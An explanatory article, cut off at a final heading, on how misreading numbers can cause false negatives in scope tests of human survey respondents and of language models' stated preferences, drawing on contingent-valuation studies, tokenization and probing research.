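# Number comprehension and false negatives in tests of whether AI models value larger stakes

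## What a scope test is and how language models read numbers

A scope test checks whether a stated preference grows when the amount at stake grows. Economists devised such tests for surveys about damage to nature. Researchers who study AI welfare, meaning the possible interests of AI systems, now run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The best-known case comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (2010, first edition 1992). Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked visitors to two shopping malls near Atlanta what their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migratory birds land and die. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, a second read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was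 $25 in all three groups.

So a hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean by a tenth, and even that difference may be noise. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, and each group had fewer than 300 usable answers after the researchers dropped about 29 percent of the responses as protests, outliers or answers without a number. Most of the statistical comparisons showed no significant difference. In one model, the 200,000-bird group was higher, but only at the 10 percent significance level. The data are therefore consistent with a modest effect of scope, but not with anything close to proportional growth.

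Exxon paid for the research after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The company expected damage claims that would include "nonuse" value, what people would pay to protect a place or a species they never expect to use or visit. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that surveys could not measure such value well enough to base payments on, but wrote that the study "does not determine the cause of this failure".

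They did discuss one possible explanation. Even 200,000 birds were only about 2 percent of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route, and the questionnaire described the percentages as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". Respondents who went by the percentage rather than the count had little reason to offer more for more birds. The researchers replied that if so, the method would be useless for most real spills, which also affect small shares of a population. That is a fair answer for a court, but it doesn't settle why people answered as they did. In pretests, people often talked about what they usually give to charity or their fair share of the cost, and either habit could produce the same figure for any number of birds. A companion survey gives another reason to doubt that large numbers alone explain the result. People didn't need to understand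 a large number to see that "all oil spills" includes small ones, yet they offered $144 on average to limit the harm from small spills and $95 to limit the harm from all spills.

In 1993 an expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration cited the bird result. By Desvousges's account, the result figured prominently in the panel's decision to require that any survey measuring nonuse value undergo a scope test with separate groups of respondents.

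A scope test can also return a degree instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose the answer follows the curve

answer = k × N^ρ

where N is the stake, k is a constant and ρ is the exponent to estimate. With ρ = 1, doubling the stake doubles the answer. With ρ = 0 the stake makes no difference. The step from $80 to $88 over a hundredfold range corresponds to a ρ of about 0.02. An exponent below 1 is no defect in itself, since someone can care about every bird and still care less about the ten-thousandth than about the first. Language models can produce very flat curves too. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had nine models rate how good or bad various gains and losses of money would feel, one at a time, and the exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37.

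### Why researchers want such a test for AI preferences

For an AI system, the stake might be a number of shutdowns, hours of dull work, or human lives. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), an experiment on whether models' preferences are consistent, included shutdown, deletion and a cut in computing capacity among its bad outcomes, and used free time as its good one. A model's answer to whether it minds being shut down is weak evidence, though asking would be much simpler than running an experiment.

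Models learn from human writing, which is full of first-person reports of fear, boredom and pleasure, so a model can produce such reports whether or not anything in it corresponds to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious and a character that denies it, a difficulty known as the gaming problem. A statement that comes from the mix of training data is good evidence about that data, but *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) states that a machine's statement about itself counts as evidence of the state it reports only if it is connected to that state.

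Wording also affects models' answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that framing alone shifted self-reports by 0.85 standard deviations in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and by 3.34 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes in five question formats. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished the models' preferences depended on the particular combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4 percent would have remained if the format changed.

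Companies already act on such measurements. Hung notes that Anthropic has committed to questioning its models before retiring them and to publishing the answers, and that two of its Claude models can end distressing conversations.

A stated preference is harder to dismiss if it grows with the stakes. A stock phrase about not wanting to be shut down would be the same for one shutdown as for a thousand. If a model's aversion rises steadily with the number, its answer at least depends on the content of the question. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) make a similar argument in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They vary the costs and rewards of a model's options, as animal researchers do to study how an animal weighs one need against another, and count it as evidence of stable preferences if a single coherent ordering explains the model's trade-offs. They argue that agreement among several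 independent measures is harder to dismiss than any one measure.

Passing would still leave much unsettled. Models learn from human writing that 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000, just as they learn from it how to talk about fear, so a model could pass using only that knowledge. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, made a related point to Fortune (2026) about a study that had found coherent expressions of good and bad feeling in AI systems. He said it remains unclear whether these systems are genuine welfare subjects, meaning beings that can be better or worse off.

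### What each mistake would cost

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes risks on both sides. One is that people who treat a being with interests as a mere object may harm it without need or limit. The paper compares this with factory farming and animal research, where practice has been slow to catch up with the evidence that animals can suffer. Harm to AI could grow faster. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has trained one can run a great many copies, and the scale of the harm could increase almost overnight.

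The opposite mistake is to attribute interests to a system that has none. People would then spend money and care on software while humans and animals went without. They might also grant AI systems legal and political rights, which could help those systems act against human interests. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that rights for AI could hinder safety work by ruling out intrusive monitoring and tests that deceive the model. Long and colleagues conclude that people can't simply err on the side of caution, as they perhaps can with animals, because both mistakes could do grave harm.

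They use "false negative" for the large mistake of taking a subject for an object. Here the term means only that a model failed a scope test even though it does value larger stakes more. This narrower error can lead to the larger one. Tagliabue and Dung warn that welfare measures like theirs are more prone to false negatives than to false positives, because a null result may mean only that the measure does not work on that model. Yet *Do LLMs have desires*, a report on the online forum LessWrong, treats a null result as evidence of absence. It found that models wrote no better when told that good work would save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake, and it suggests assuming by default that these models have no desires. That may be right, but the inference assumes that the models registered the stake. When the stake is a number, whether they did depends on how they read numbers.

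### How a number gets into a model and back out

A language model does not receive "200000" as a quantity. A program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ in how they cut numerals, the written forms of numbers. Meta's Llama 2 takes every digit separately. Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4 take up to three digits at a time, starting from the left. For the bird survey's numbers this gives:

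| Numeral | Digit by digit | In threes from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| 20000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 00 |
| 200000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 000 |
| 200,000 | 2 / 0 / 0 / , / 0 / 0 / 0 | 200 / , / 000 |

In the right-hand column, the three numerals without commas all start with the token 200 and differ only in the zeros that follow. Adding a comma changes how a numeral is split into tokens, and "200 thousand" produces yet another sequence. People read 200000, 200,000 and "200 thousand" as the same number. A model has to map the different token sequences to the same value, and how well it does so should be measured.

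The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden activations. If the model represents how large 200,000 is, that information must be somewhere in them.

Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple statistical model that tries to read a quantity off the activations. They feed the language model many sentences with known numbers, record the activation vector h at some layer, and fit a formula such as

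estimated log₁₀(N) = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. On this scale 20 sits at 1.3 and 20,000 at 4.3. The researchers then try the formula on numbers that they left out of the fitting. If it places those correctly, the activations hold information about size. Whether the model draws on that information when it answers is a separate matter, and a probe alone cannot settle it.

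Whether the model can reason in writing before it answers also matters. If the instructions demand a bare rating, the model must go from question to rating in one pass through its layers. If it may reason first, it can write that 20,000 is a thousand times 20, then read that sentence before giving the rating. Written reasoning therefore gives the model a second chance to take the number into account, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Does Chat GPT display scope insensitivity*, an informal test, got flat answers even when the model spelled out its reasoning, though its author trusted this result least. The *Dillon Plunkett* page of MATS, a research programme, lists possible projects for fellows, including the open question of how a model's immediate self-reports differ from those it gives after long reasoning.

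The last distinction is between base models and post-trained ones. A base model has learned only to continue text, by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further on sample dialogues and feedback about its answers to produce the assistant that the public uses. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes an account from Anthropic on which this post-training draws out and refines an Assistant persona that helps govern the model's behaviour. This matters for a scope test because a developer may have trained the assistant to give a set answer to questions about its own feelings, and that answer will not change with the number in the question. A base model has no such training, but it continues the text in whatever voice the text suggests, so its answer may belong to an imagined speaker. Pairs of models that started from the same base can help isolate the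 effect of post-training, which is why Hung included one such pair, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3.

Suppose a post-trained model rates the prospect of 20 shutdowns 7 out of 10 for badness and, in a fresh conversation, also rates 20,000 shutdowns 7. It may have misread the longer numeral, read it correctly but not used it in the answer, or had no reference point for using the scale. Or it may give the extra 19,980 shutdowns no weight. Each of these would produce the same two ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which one happened.

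## Why one flat response fits several explanations

A model has to take three steps to get from the numeral in a question to the rating in its answer. It forms a magnitude m(N) from the numeral for the number N. It gives that magnitude a value v(m) for how good or bad the outcome is. Then it turns the value into an answer r(v), such as a whole number from 0 to 10. A researcher who runs a scope test knows only N and the answer.

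The explanations for why the model rated both 20 and 20,000 shutdowns 7 out of 10 apply at different points in this chain. The model may have misread the number, so that m(20,000) is close to m(20). It may have read the number correctly but not used it, so that m is right but doesn't affect v. It may be indifferent to scale, so that m enters v but v hardly rises. Or it may compress its responses, so that v rises but r(v) stays at 7.

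These losses multiply. If N is on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is one step, then roughly

slope of the answer = reading × use × valuing × responding

where each factor is the share of the change that gets through that part of the chain. A slope of a tenth of the full one could come from a single factor of 0.1 with the other three intact. It could also come from four factors of 0.56, and then no single explanation would be the right one.

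Language models do show such losses. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked small open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. The models were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, where chance was 50, yet probes on their activations identified the larger number in over 90 percent of cases. This looks like non-use, although the probes were trained on the task and the models had only one worked example. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* provides evidence of response compression in an experiment on gains and losses of money. Two models whose ratings were very flat when they rated each amount in isolation gave nearly proportional ratings when they saw all the amounts in one prompt. The numerals were the same, so misreading is unlikely to explain the flatness.

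Economists see a similar problem in surveys about small reductions in the risk of death, where people often offer to pay about the same for a larger reduction as for a smaller one. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, cite a review of 405 such studies, of which fewer than 20 percent showed even a weak response to the size of the reduction. They give two possible reasons: the curvature of people's preferences, and the difficulty of understanding a risk like 1 in 100,000. The usual analysis considers only preferences and, as *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions* notes, assumes that the subject understands what is on offer. That is reasonable for people, who can be told, while animals have to learn it by experience. A language model can be told too, but we can't be sure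 it understands.

### Two models with the same curve

Suppose model A reads every number correctly, so m = N, and its value rises with the natural logarithm:

v = a·ln(N)

Model B does not perceive N. It perceives ln(N), and it values what it perceives in direct proportion:

v = a·m = a·ln(N)

For both models, a tenfold increase adds a·ln(10), or 2.303a. Going from 20,000 birds to 200,000 therefore adds as much as going from 2,000 to 20,000, although it involves ten times as many extra birds. Model A gives each further bird less weight than the one before. Model B does not, but it represents large numbers as closer together than they are. If both models convert value into answers in the same way, no number of ratings can distinguish them.

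A model C could produce the same curve as models A and B by reading N correctly, valuing every bird equally and then converting its values to the rating scale logarithmically. The ratings reveal only the combined effect of the three steps, so any bend in the curve, logarithmic or not, could come from a different step and leave every answer the same. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a·ln(N) + b often fits models' choices between quantities very well, but this fit is as consistent with model B as with model A.

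Researchers have debated this question about humans for some time. Diminishing marginal utility, which is model A's explanation, is the textbook reason a second $100 matters less than the first. *Assessing “Economic Value”*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports three studies in which part of the effect seemed to come from how people turn the symbol "100" into a sense of quantity.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, extended this idea to explain why people often refuse small bets at better than fair odds. In their model, people want as much money as possible on average, but they choose by a noisy, logarithmic sense of the amounts. They tend to underestimate the larger, risky payoff and so turn the bet down, which makes them look risk-averse because of how they perceive numbers. Curved utility can also explain these refusals, but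 a curve steep enough to do so would make people refuse enormously favourable large bets too, which seems plainly false.

Under this theory, a person can read the digits correctly and still have an imprecise sense of the amount. Someone who misreads a digit is more likely to mistake $34.13 for $44.13 than for $34.89, but someone with an imprecise sense of size is more likely to confuse it with $34.89, the closer amount. Khaw and colleagues allow that a person may repeat the payoffs exactly and still choose by a rough sense of their size. Asking a model to repeat the number is therefore a weak check in a scope test, because the model can copy "20,000" from the prompt without representing how large 20,000 is.

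### A logarithmic code keeps the information

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found roughly logarithmic spacing of numbers inside several small open models. Such a scale would not by itself identify model B, because taking a logarithm loses no information. The natural logarithms of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 are 7.60, 9.90 and 12.21, and the exponential function turns each of them back into the original number. Engineers multiplied accurately for centuries on slide rules, which have logarithmic scales.

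The logarithm does change the effect of errors. An error of fixed size on a logarithmic scale is a fixed percentage of the number, so a model that encodes numbers this way might be off by 40 at 2,000 and by 4,000 at 200,000. Such errors are harmless for most scope tests. Yuchi and colleagues could read numbers off one model's activations with a typical error of 2.3 percent in simple artificial sentences and 19 percent in scientific papers, and even the larger error is small enough to tell 2,000 from 20,000 easily.

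So a logarithmic code is compatible with model A if a later step can recover N or otherwise correct for the logarithmic scale. Model B results only if a later step treats ln(N) as the amount itself, and the spacing alone cannot show whether that happens.

### Noise widens the scatter, shrinkage flattens the slope

People often call both of the following "misreading", but they leave different traces in the data. Suppose the rating is a constant plus β·m, where β is the weight that the model gives to size. With random reading error, m is ln(N) plus an error that averages out to zero. The average rating still climbs with slope β, and the errors only spread individual ratings around the line. More data will then reveal the slope. (An exception arises near the top of the scale, where errors can push ratings down but not up, so the average flattens too.)

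Shrinkage pulls every reading towards some familiar size:

m = s·ln(N) + (1 − s)·μ

where μ is the logarithm of the familiar size and s lies between 0 and 1. The slope is now s·β, and more data will not restore it. Imagine a model that would add one point to its rating for each tenfold increase. From 20 to 20,000 shutdowns it should go up by three points. With s = 0.1 it goes up by 0.3, which can vanish when the model rounds to a whole number.

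Noise can also cause shrinkage. A reader who knows that its impressions are unreliable makes smaller errors on average if it leans on what it expects. In Khaw and colleagues' model the best compromise is

s = τ² / (τ² + σm²)

where σm is the size of the reading noise and τ is the spread of the numbers that the reader expects, both on the logarithmic scale. If the two are equal, s is 0.5, and a hundredfold increase seems like a tenfold one.

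The formula implies that a reader can give consistent answers even when it reads numbers poorly. The scatter of its estimates is s·σm, which is greatest when σm equals τ and falls as σm rises further, because a very noisy reader gives its impressions little weight and mostly reports what it expected. When σm is seven times τ, the scatter is less than a third of its peak and s is only 0.02, so the answers are both flat and consistent.

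Language models' estimates shrink in this way on some tasks. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate positions, length ratios, distances and durations. They fitted each answer as a weighted average of the true value and a prior expectation, with a separate term for response noise. Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of length ratios drifted towards the middle of the range, much as human estimates do. Ma and colleagues warn that this pattern alone doesn't prove that a model reasons about uncertainty, since a crude rule that pulls estimates towards a fixed anchor produces the same pattern. Their stimuli were mostly drawings and transcripts, so the result is weak evidence of how models read numerals.

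Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found the same drift over a much wider range. They asked 15 open models 529 questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. When the true answer was ten times larger, the models' typical estimates were only about 3.3 to 6.2 times larger. The models had to estimate facts about the world rather than read a number from the prompt, so this result too is only an analogy for a scope test.

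More usefully, they found that averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent, because about 91 percent of the variance in the errors was shared by all of a model's answers to the same question. The general drift towards the middle explained only a minor part of that shared error.

In a scope test with a bare rating, repeated runs of the same prompt are likely to share errors. The prompt produces essentially the same activations every time, and chance enters only when the model picks its answer from the probabilities it has computed. If the model misreads "20,000" once, it will misread it the same way on all hundred repetitions. Researchers who want reading errors to show up as scatter have to vary the wording and the exact numbers.

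### Forced choices have the same problem

Some researchers avoid rating scales and ask the model to choose between two outcomes. This removes one source of response compression, but reading and valuing remain entangled. Suppose the model perceives each number as its logarithm plus independent noise of size σm, multiplies by its weight β, and chooses the option with the higher value, with further noise of size σv in the comparison. For two good outcomes of sizes N1 and N2, where N2 is larger, the probability of choosing N2 is

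P = Φ( β·ln(N2/N1) / √(σv² + 2β²σm²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive score into a probability near 1. The factor of 2 appears because the model reads two numbers, each with its own error. The value noise σv is 1 in every row below.

| Weight on size (β) | Reading noise (σm) | Chooses the larger when it is double | Chooses the larger when it is tenfold |
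|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| extremely large | 1 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The second and third rows describe a model that reads numbers badly and one that reads them perfectly but gives size a little over half the weight. Their choices match at every ratio because the formula depends only on β divided by the square root. The model in the last row gives almost no weight to anything except size, but it still picks the double amount only 69 percent of the time because no preference, however strong, makes up for reading numbers imprecisely.

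The table also shows that random noise cannot explain every flat result. Even with heavy noise (σm = 1), the model chooses the tenfold amount 91 percent of the time and would choose a hundredfold amount more than 99 percent of the time. Random error can therefore easily spoil a test that compares 1,000 with 2,000, but it has little effect on one that compares 2,000 with 200,000. A flat result in the second test would have to come from strong shrinkage, a systematic misreading or a break further along the chain.

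For reading noise alone to produce the bird survey's exponent of about 0.02, the noise would have to be seven times as large as the spread of expected numbers. If that spread were a factor of ten, a person going by feel would pick 200,000 over 2,000 only 58 percent of the time. But people can typically tell quantities apart when they differ by only 10 to 25 percent, according to figures Cacioli cites. Noisy perception may therefore have contributed to the survey's result, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

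### What a failed test is worth

Suppose that models which value larger stakes more fail a scope test 10 percent of the time, while indifferent models fail 90 percent of the time and pass the rest by luck. A failure then divides the odds that a model values larger stakes by 9, so someone who began at even odds would end at a probability of 10 percent.

Now suppose that 40 percent of valuing models misread the number, and that those models pass only 10 percent of the time. The failure rate among valuing models becomes

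0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

and a failure divides the odds by 0.90/0.42, or about 2.1. The same person now ends at 32 percent. A pass suffers less from the misreading, because it still multiplies the odds by 5.8 where it used to multiply them by 9. These rates are only illustrative, but the lopsidedness is general: when misreading is common, a failure loses more of its meaning than a pass does.

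Repeating the test helps little, because a model that misreads a numeral once will probably misread it every time. If each test were an independent chance to fail, three failures in a row would divide the original odds that the model values larger stakes by 729. But the 40 percent of valuing models that misread would fail all three tests 73 percent of the time, just as indifferent models do. Three failures therefore divide the odds by only about 2.5, and further failures would not raise that figure. Checking whether the model read the number correctly helps more. Suppose a separate check passes every model that reads correctly and, by luck, one misreader in five. A single failed scope test from a model that passed the check then divides the odds by about 4.6.

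Misreading numbers doesn't explain every null result. The LessWrong experiment on writing quality compared a stake of 1,000 lives with no stake, so a model that misread 1,000 as 100 would still have had lives to save. More likely, the model didn't use the information about the stake or was indifferent to the lives.

### What could break the tie

More answers to the same question won't separate the explanations, so the researcher has to change something that affects only one link of the chain. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) did this with people by varying the order of two options. Thirty participants chose between a sure sum and a 55 percent chance of a larger one, shown one after the other. They had to hold the first option in memory, where amounts become noisier and are pulled more towards the middle of the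 range. When the gamble came first, participants on average favoured it at low stakes and avoided it at high ones. The sums were the same in both orders, so a fixed taste for risk cannot explain why the order mattered, and a standard utility model did not reproduce the pattern. The experiment showed amounts as clouds of dots, but a second one with 58 people and written numerals gave similar results.

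Researchers can make two simple changes when testing language models. One is to write the same quantity differently, such as 200,000 as "200 thousand" or 2 × 10^5. The value of saving that many birds doesn't depend on the notation, so if the rating changes, the likely cause is how the model reads the number, or perhaps a notation that draws more of the model's attention to it.

The other is to change the good and keep the numerals the same. Suppose a model's ratings rise steeply from 2,000 to 200,000 human lives but stay flat from 2,000 to 200,000 shutdowns. Poor reading of those numerals would have flattened both curves, so the difference must arise after the model reads them. *Utility Engineering* fitted a separate slope, *a*, for each good. The logarithmic shape that the goods share could come from how the model reads numerals, but differences between the slopes are harder to explain that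 way.

This reasoning assumes that a model reads "200,000" the same way whatever noun follows it. Cacioli's results give this some support, since the spacing of numbers depended on the numeral and not the surrounding sentence. But Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may represent numbers differently depending on their role, which would explain why their probe did worse on scientific papers.

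| Cause of the flat response | New numeral, same quantity | New good, same numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of one notation | Ratings can change | Flat for every good |
| Compression shared by all notations | No change | Flattened for every good |
| Non-use | Usually no change | Can be flat for one good only |
| Indifference to scale | No change | Flat only for goods where size carries little weight |
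| Response compression | No change | Flat wherever values crowd together on the scale |

Changing the good does not separate non-use from indifference. A model with a trained stock answer about shutdown would give flat ratings for shutdowns and steep ratings for lives, just as it would if it didn't care how often it was shut down. Another option is to use quantities that are easier to understand. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose this for human surveys, with risk reductions of whole percentage points, but they point out that it also changes the value. A larger benefit takes a larger share of a person's budget, so the answers need a correction afterwards.

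Changing how the numbers are written can miss a different error, which is compression shared by every notation. If every notation leads to the same compressed magnitude, the ratings will agree across notations and still be too flat. People might compress some notations more than others, since *The Influence of Basic Cognitive Processes on Economic Decision Making* finds that the decimal place-value system shapes how they compress written numbers. Language models may use a shared scale, since Yuchi and colleagues could read both ordinary and scientific notation from the same activations with a single formula. Agreement between notations rules out an error peculiar to one of them. To detect shared compression, researchers need a task that uses the same numbers and has a known correct answer, such as a neutral comparison task.

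## Human surveys that separated misunderstanding a number from not caring

Surveys about safety come close to having a known right answer, because standard economic theory predicts how much more people should pay as a small cut in their own risk of dying gets larger. Nobody could say how much more a household should pay to save 200,000 birds than 2,000, so people could disagree about whether offering similar amounts for both was a mistake.

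James Hammitt's *Evaluating Contingent Valuation of Environmental Health Risks* (2000) gives an example for contingent valuation, the economists' name for surveys that ask people what they would pay. In the example, a person earns $40,000 a year, has a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year, and values safety at a rate of $500 for each 1 in 10,000 off that risk. Cutting the risk by 2 in 10,000 should be worth almost twice as much to this person as cutting it by 1 in 10,000. It is worth slightly less than double partly because the person has less money left after paying for the first reduction. People also have less reason to hold on to their money when they are likely to die anyway, so a person will pay slightly less for each further reduction as the risk falls.

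Both effects are small here. Paying $500 out of $40,000 lowers what the person would pay for safety by at most 1.25 percent, if that amount rises no faster than income, as the available studies suggested. The second effect is about one part in 10,000. The smaller cut is therefore worth between $493.74 and $500 and the larger one between $974.80 and $1,000, so the larger cut is worth at least 1.95 times as much as the smaller.

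Hammitt's arithmetic makes curved preferences an unlikely reason for flat answers, although Herrera-Araujo and colleagues listed them as a possible one, alongside poor understanding. Ordinary curvature can explain a payment ratio of 1.95 but not one of 1.1. A threshold could explain the lower ratio, because someone who treats a risk of 27 in 10,000 as no risk would pay for the first reduction and nothing for the second. Hammitt considered such thresholds an ad hoc excuse and pointed out that they could just as easily make the payment more than double.

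### What people offered

Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the surveys published since 1980 that had asked people to pay for numerically stated cuts in health risks. Only 14 of the 25 they found showed how payment varied with the size of the cut. Payment rose significantly with size in 11 of the 14, but always by much less than in proportion. In one British survey from 1985, people considered a bus trip abroad with an 8 in 100,000 risk of death. They offered £137 on average to cut the risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to cut it by 7 in 100,000. The median was £50 for both cuts, and 42 percent of respondents offered the same amount for each.

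Hammitt and Graham also ran telephone surveys, published in 1999 with the review. Alan Krupnick and colleagues describe some of the results in a paper in the US Environmental Protection Agency's workshop volume *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). When the cut in risk from an airbag doubled from 5 to 10 in 10,000, the amount respondents said they would pay rose by only 23 percent. When the cut went from 10 to 15 in 10,000, the amount rose by 6 percent, while theory predicts nearly 50 percent. Thirty-two percent of the respondents did not know that 5/100,000 is smaller than 1/10,000.

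Ratio bias, the tendency to judge a ratio by its top number and neglect the bottom one, would produce that error. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red bean, and you can choose between a bowl with 1 red bean among 10 and a bowl with 9 among 100. Some people prefer the second bowl because it has more red beans, although the chance of winning is 9 percent instead of 10. In the same way, 5/100,000 can look larger than 1/10,000 because 5 is larger than 1. People who make this mistake read the digits correctly but misjudge the size of the ratio. Krupnick and colleagues found that surveys could largely avoid the problem by giving all risks the same denominator.

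According to Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, Hammitt and Graham repeated their analysis with only the people who had answered a probability question correctly, and it made no difference. Comparing a risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year didn't help either. People who were more confident in their answers came close to the theory. One question may be too crude to identify who understands probabilities, or people may understand them but not apply that knowledge when they name a price.

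### Airbags and 25,000 dots

Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham then varied how they showed the risk while keeping the benefit the same. They recruited 1,456 people across the United States by dialling random telephone numbers, posted materials to them, and interviewed 1,104 between November 1998 and March 1999. The product was a side-impact airbag that would lower the yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some respondents were told that their current risk was 2.0 in 10,000 and others that it was 2.5, so the airbag would reduce the risk by either 5 or 10 in 100,000. The interviewer asked whether they would pay a certain sum, such as $100, and then asked about a higher or lower sum, depending on the answer.

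The researchers also randomly assigned respondents to four groups that differed in which visual aid they received, if any. One group saw a ladder of risks on a linear scale and another saw one on a logarithmic scale. Both ladders marked familiar dangers, such as dying in a fire (1.5 in 100,000 a year), and illustrated risks with community sizes, so that 1 in 10,000 meant one death in a small town. A third group received a large sheet with 25,000 dots and a page explaining how many that is (roughly the number of days a person has lived by age 70). The fourth group had no aid.

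| Visual aid | Respondents | Median payment, cut of 5 in 100,000 | Median payment, cut of 10 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 288 | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 264 | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | 275 | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

In the published version, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001), willingness to pay varied with the size of the risk reduction when respondents had any of the three aids, but not when they had none. It was consistent with proportionality for the logarithmic scale and the dots, but not for the linear scale. The linear scale's result is doubtful because its ratio of 1.37 was not significantly different from 1 in the preliminary analysis.

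A sheet of dots gives people no new reason to value their safety, so if seeing it makes them pay twice as much for twice the safety, the people who didn't see it probably cared about the difference too. Compared with the group that had no aid, the median payment was higher for the large risk reduction and lower for the small one, so the dots did not simply make everyone value airbags more.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each ratio comes from two groups of fewer than 150 people on average. Hammitt's reported standard errors imply a gap of about 1.95 standard errors between the dots group and the unaided group, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and a gap of about 1.45 for the logarithmic scale. So an effect in one group and none in another doesn't quite establish that the aid made the difference. Even if it did, the dots may have helped people understand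 the risk or merely drawn their attention to it. The experiment is therefore evidence against indifference, but it doesn't distinguish misreading the number from not using it. The ladders also don't show that a logarithmic layout is better in itself, because they combined a scale with comparisons and analogies.

### From billions to dollars per person

Government budgets pose the opposite problem because their numbers are too large to picture. Saiewitz and Piercey (2019), in *Too Big to Comprehend?*, found that support for a spending bill was about the same whether it cost $718 billion or $718 million. When they gave the cost per household, $5,744 or $5.74, support depended on the amount.

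*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) describes four online experiments with about 400 Americans each. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well a Covid-19 relief package would address the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment of either $1,200 or $24,000 to each taxpayer. In both cases, the larger sum was 20 times the smaller. The larger sum raised ratings by about 35 points when it was a payment to each taxpayer, but by only about 10 when it was a national total.

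A purely logarithmic sense of number would treat both steps as equal, so Boyce-Jacino and colleagues concluded that people compress large numbers even more than a logarithm does. That follows only if the two steps are worth the same. Participants may have read all four figures correctly and valued the steps differently, because a $24,000 cheque makes a large difference to a person's finances that year and a national package pays for much besides cheques. The researchers warned that the national and personal conditions were not directly equivalent.

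Their next two experiments avoided this problem by using a task that had a correct answer and didn't depend on preferences. Participants saw the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect ranking. Some saw national totals and others saw the cost per person, so that $600 million became $2. Eight programmes form 28 pairs, and guessing would put 14 of them in the right order on average. Participants ordered an average of 17.9 pairs correctly with national totals and 19.2 with costs per person.

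Costs per person might be easier only because they are familiar. To check, the researchers invented a unit, the capitol dome, equal to $20 million, their estimate for the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. Although this unit was unfamiliar, participants who saw costs of 1 to 750 domes ranked 19.9 pairs correctly, against 18.3 for those who saw dollar totals.

In the last experiment, participants chose which of two programmes to fund. They picked the cheaper one 69.4 percent of the time when they saw costs per person and 62.9 percent when they saw national totals. Half the pairs differed only in price, while in the rest there could be good reasons to pay more. The improvements in the two ranking tasks and the funding task were reliable but small, ranging from 0.23 to 0.29 standard deviations, and people still made many errors with the small numbers.

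Boyce-Jacino and colleagues attribute the gains from rescaling to a noisier mental representation of large numbers. They argue that low motivation is not the cause, since participants earned money for accuracy. But rescaling changed more than the size of the numbers. With "$3 billion" and "$600 million", the higher cost has the smaller number in digits, and only the words show that it is higher. Per person these costs become $10 and $2, and in domes they become 150 and 30, so the higher cost also has the larger number. Some participants may have remembered the digits and forgotten the word. The same could have happened with Saiewitz and Piercey's bills, whose national costs differed by a single letter. Writing every total in millions, such as $3,000 million and $600 million, would separate the two explanations.

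### Numerical skill

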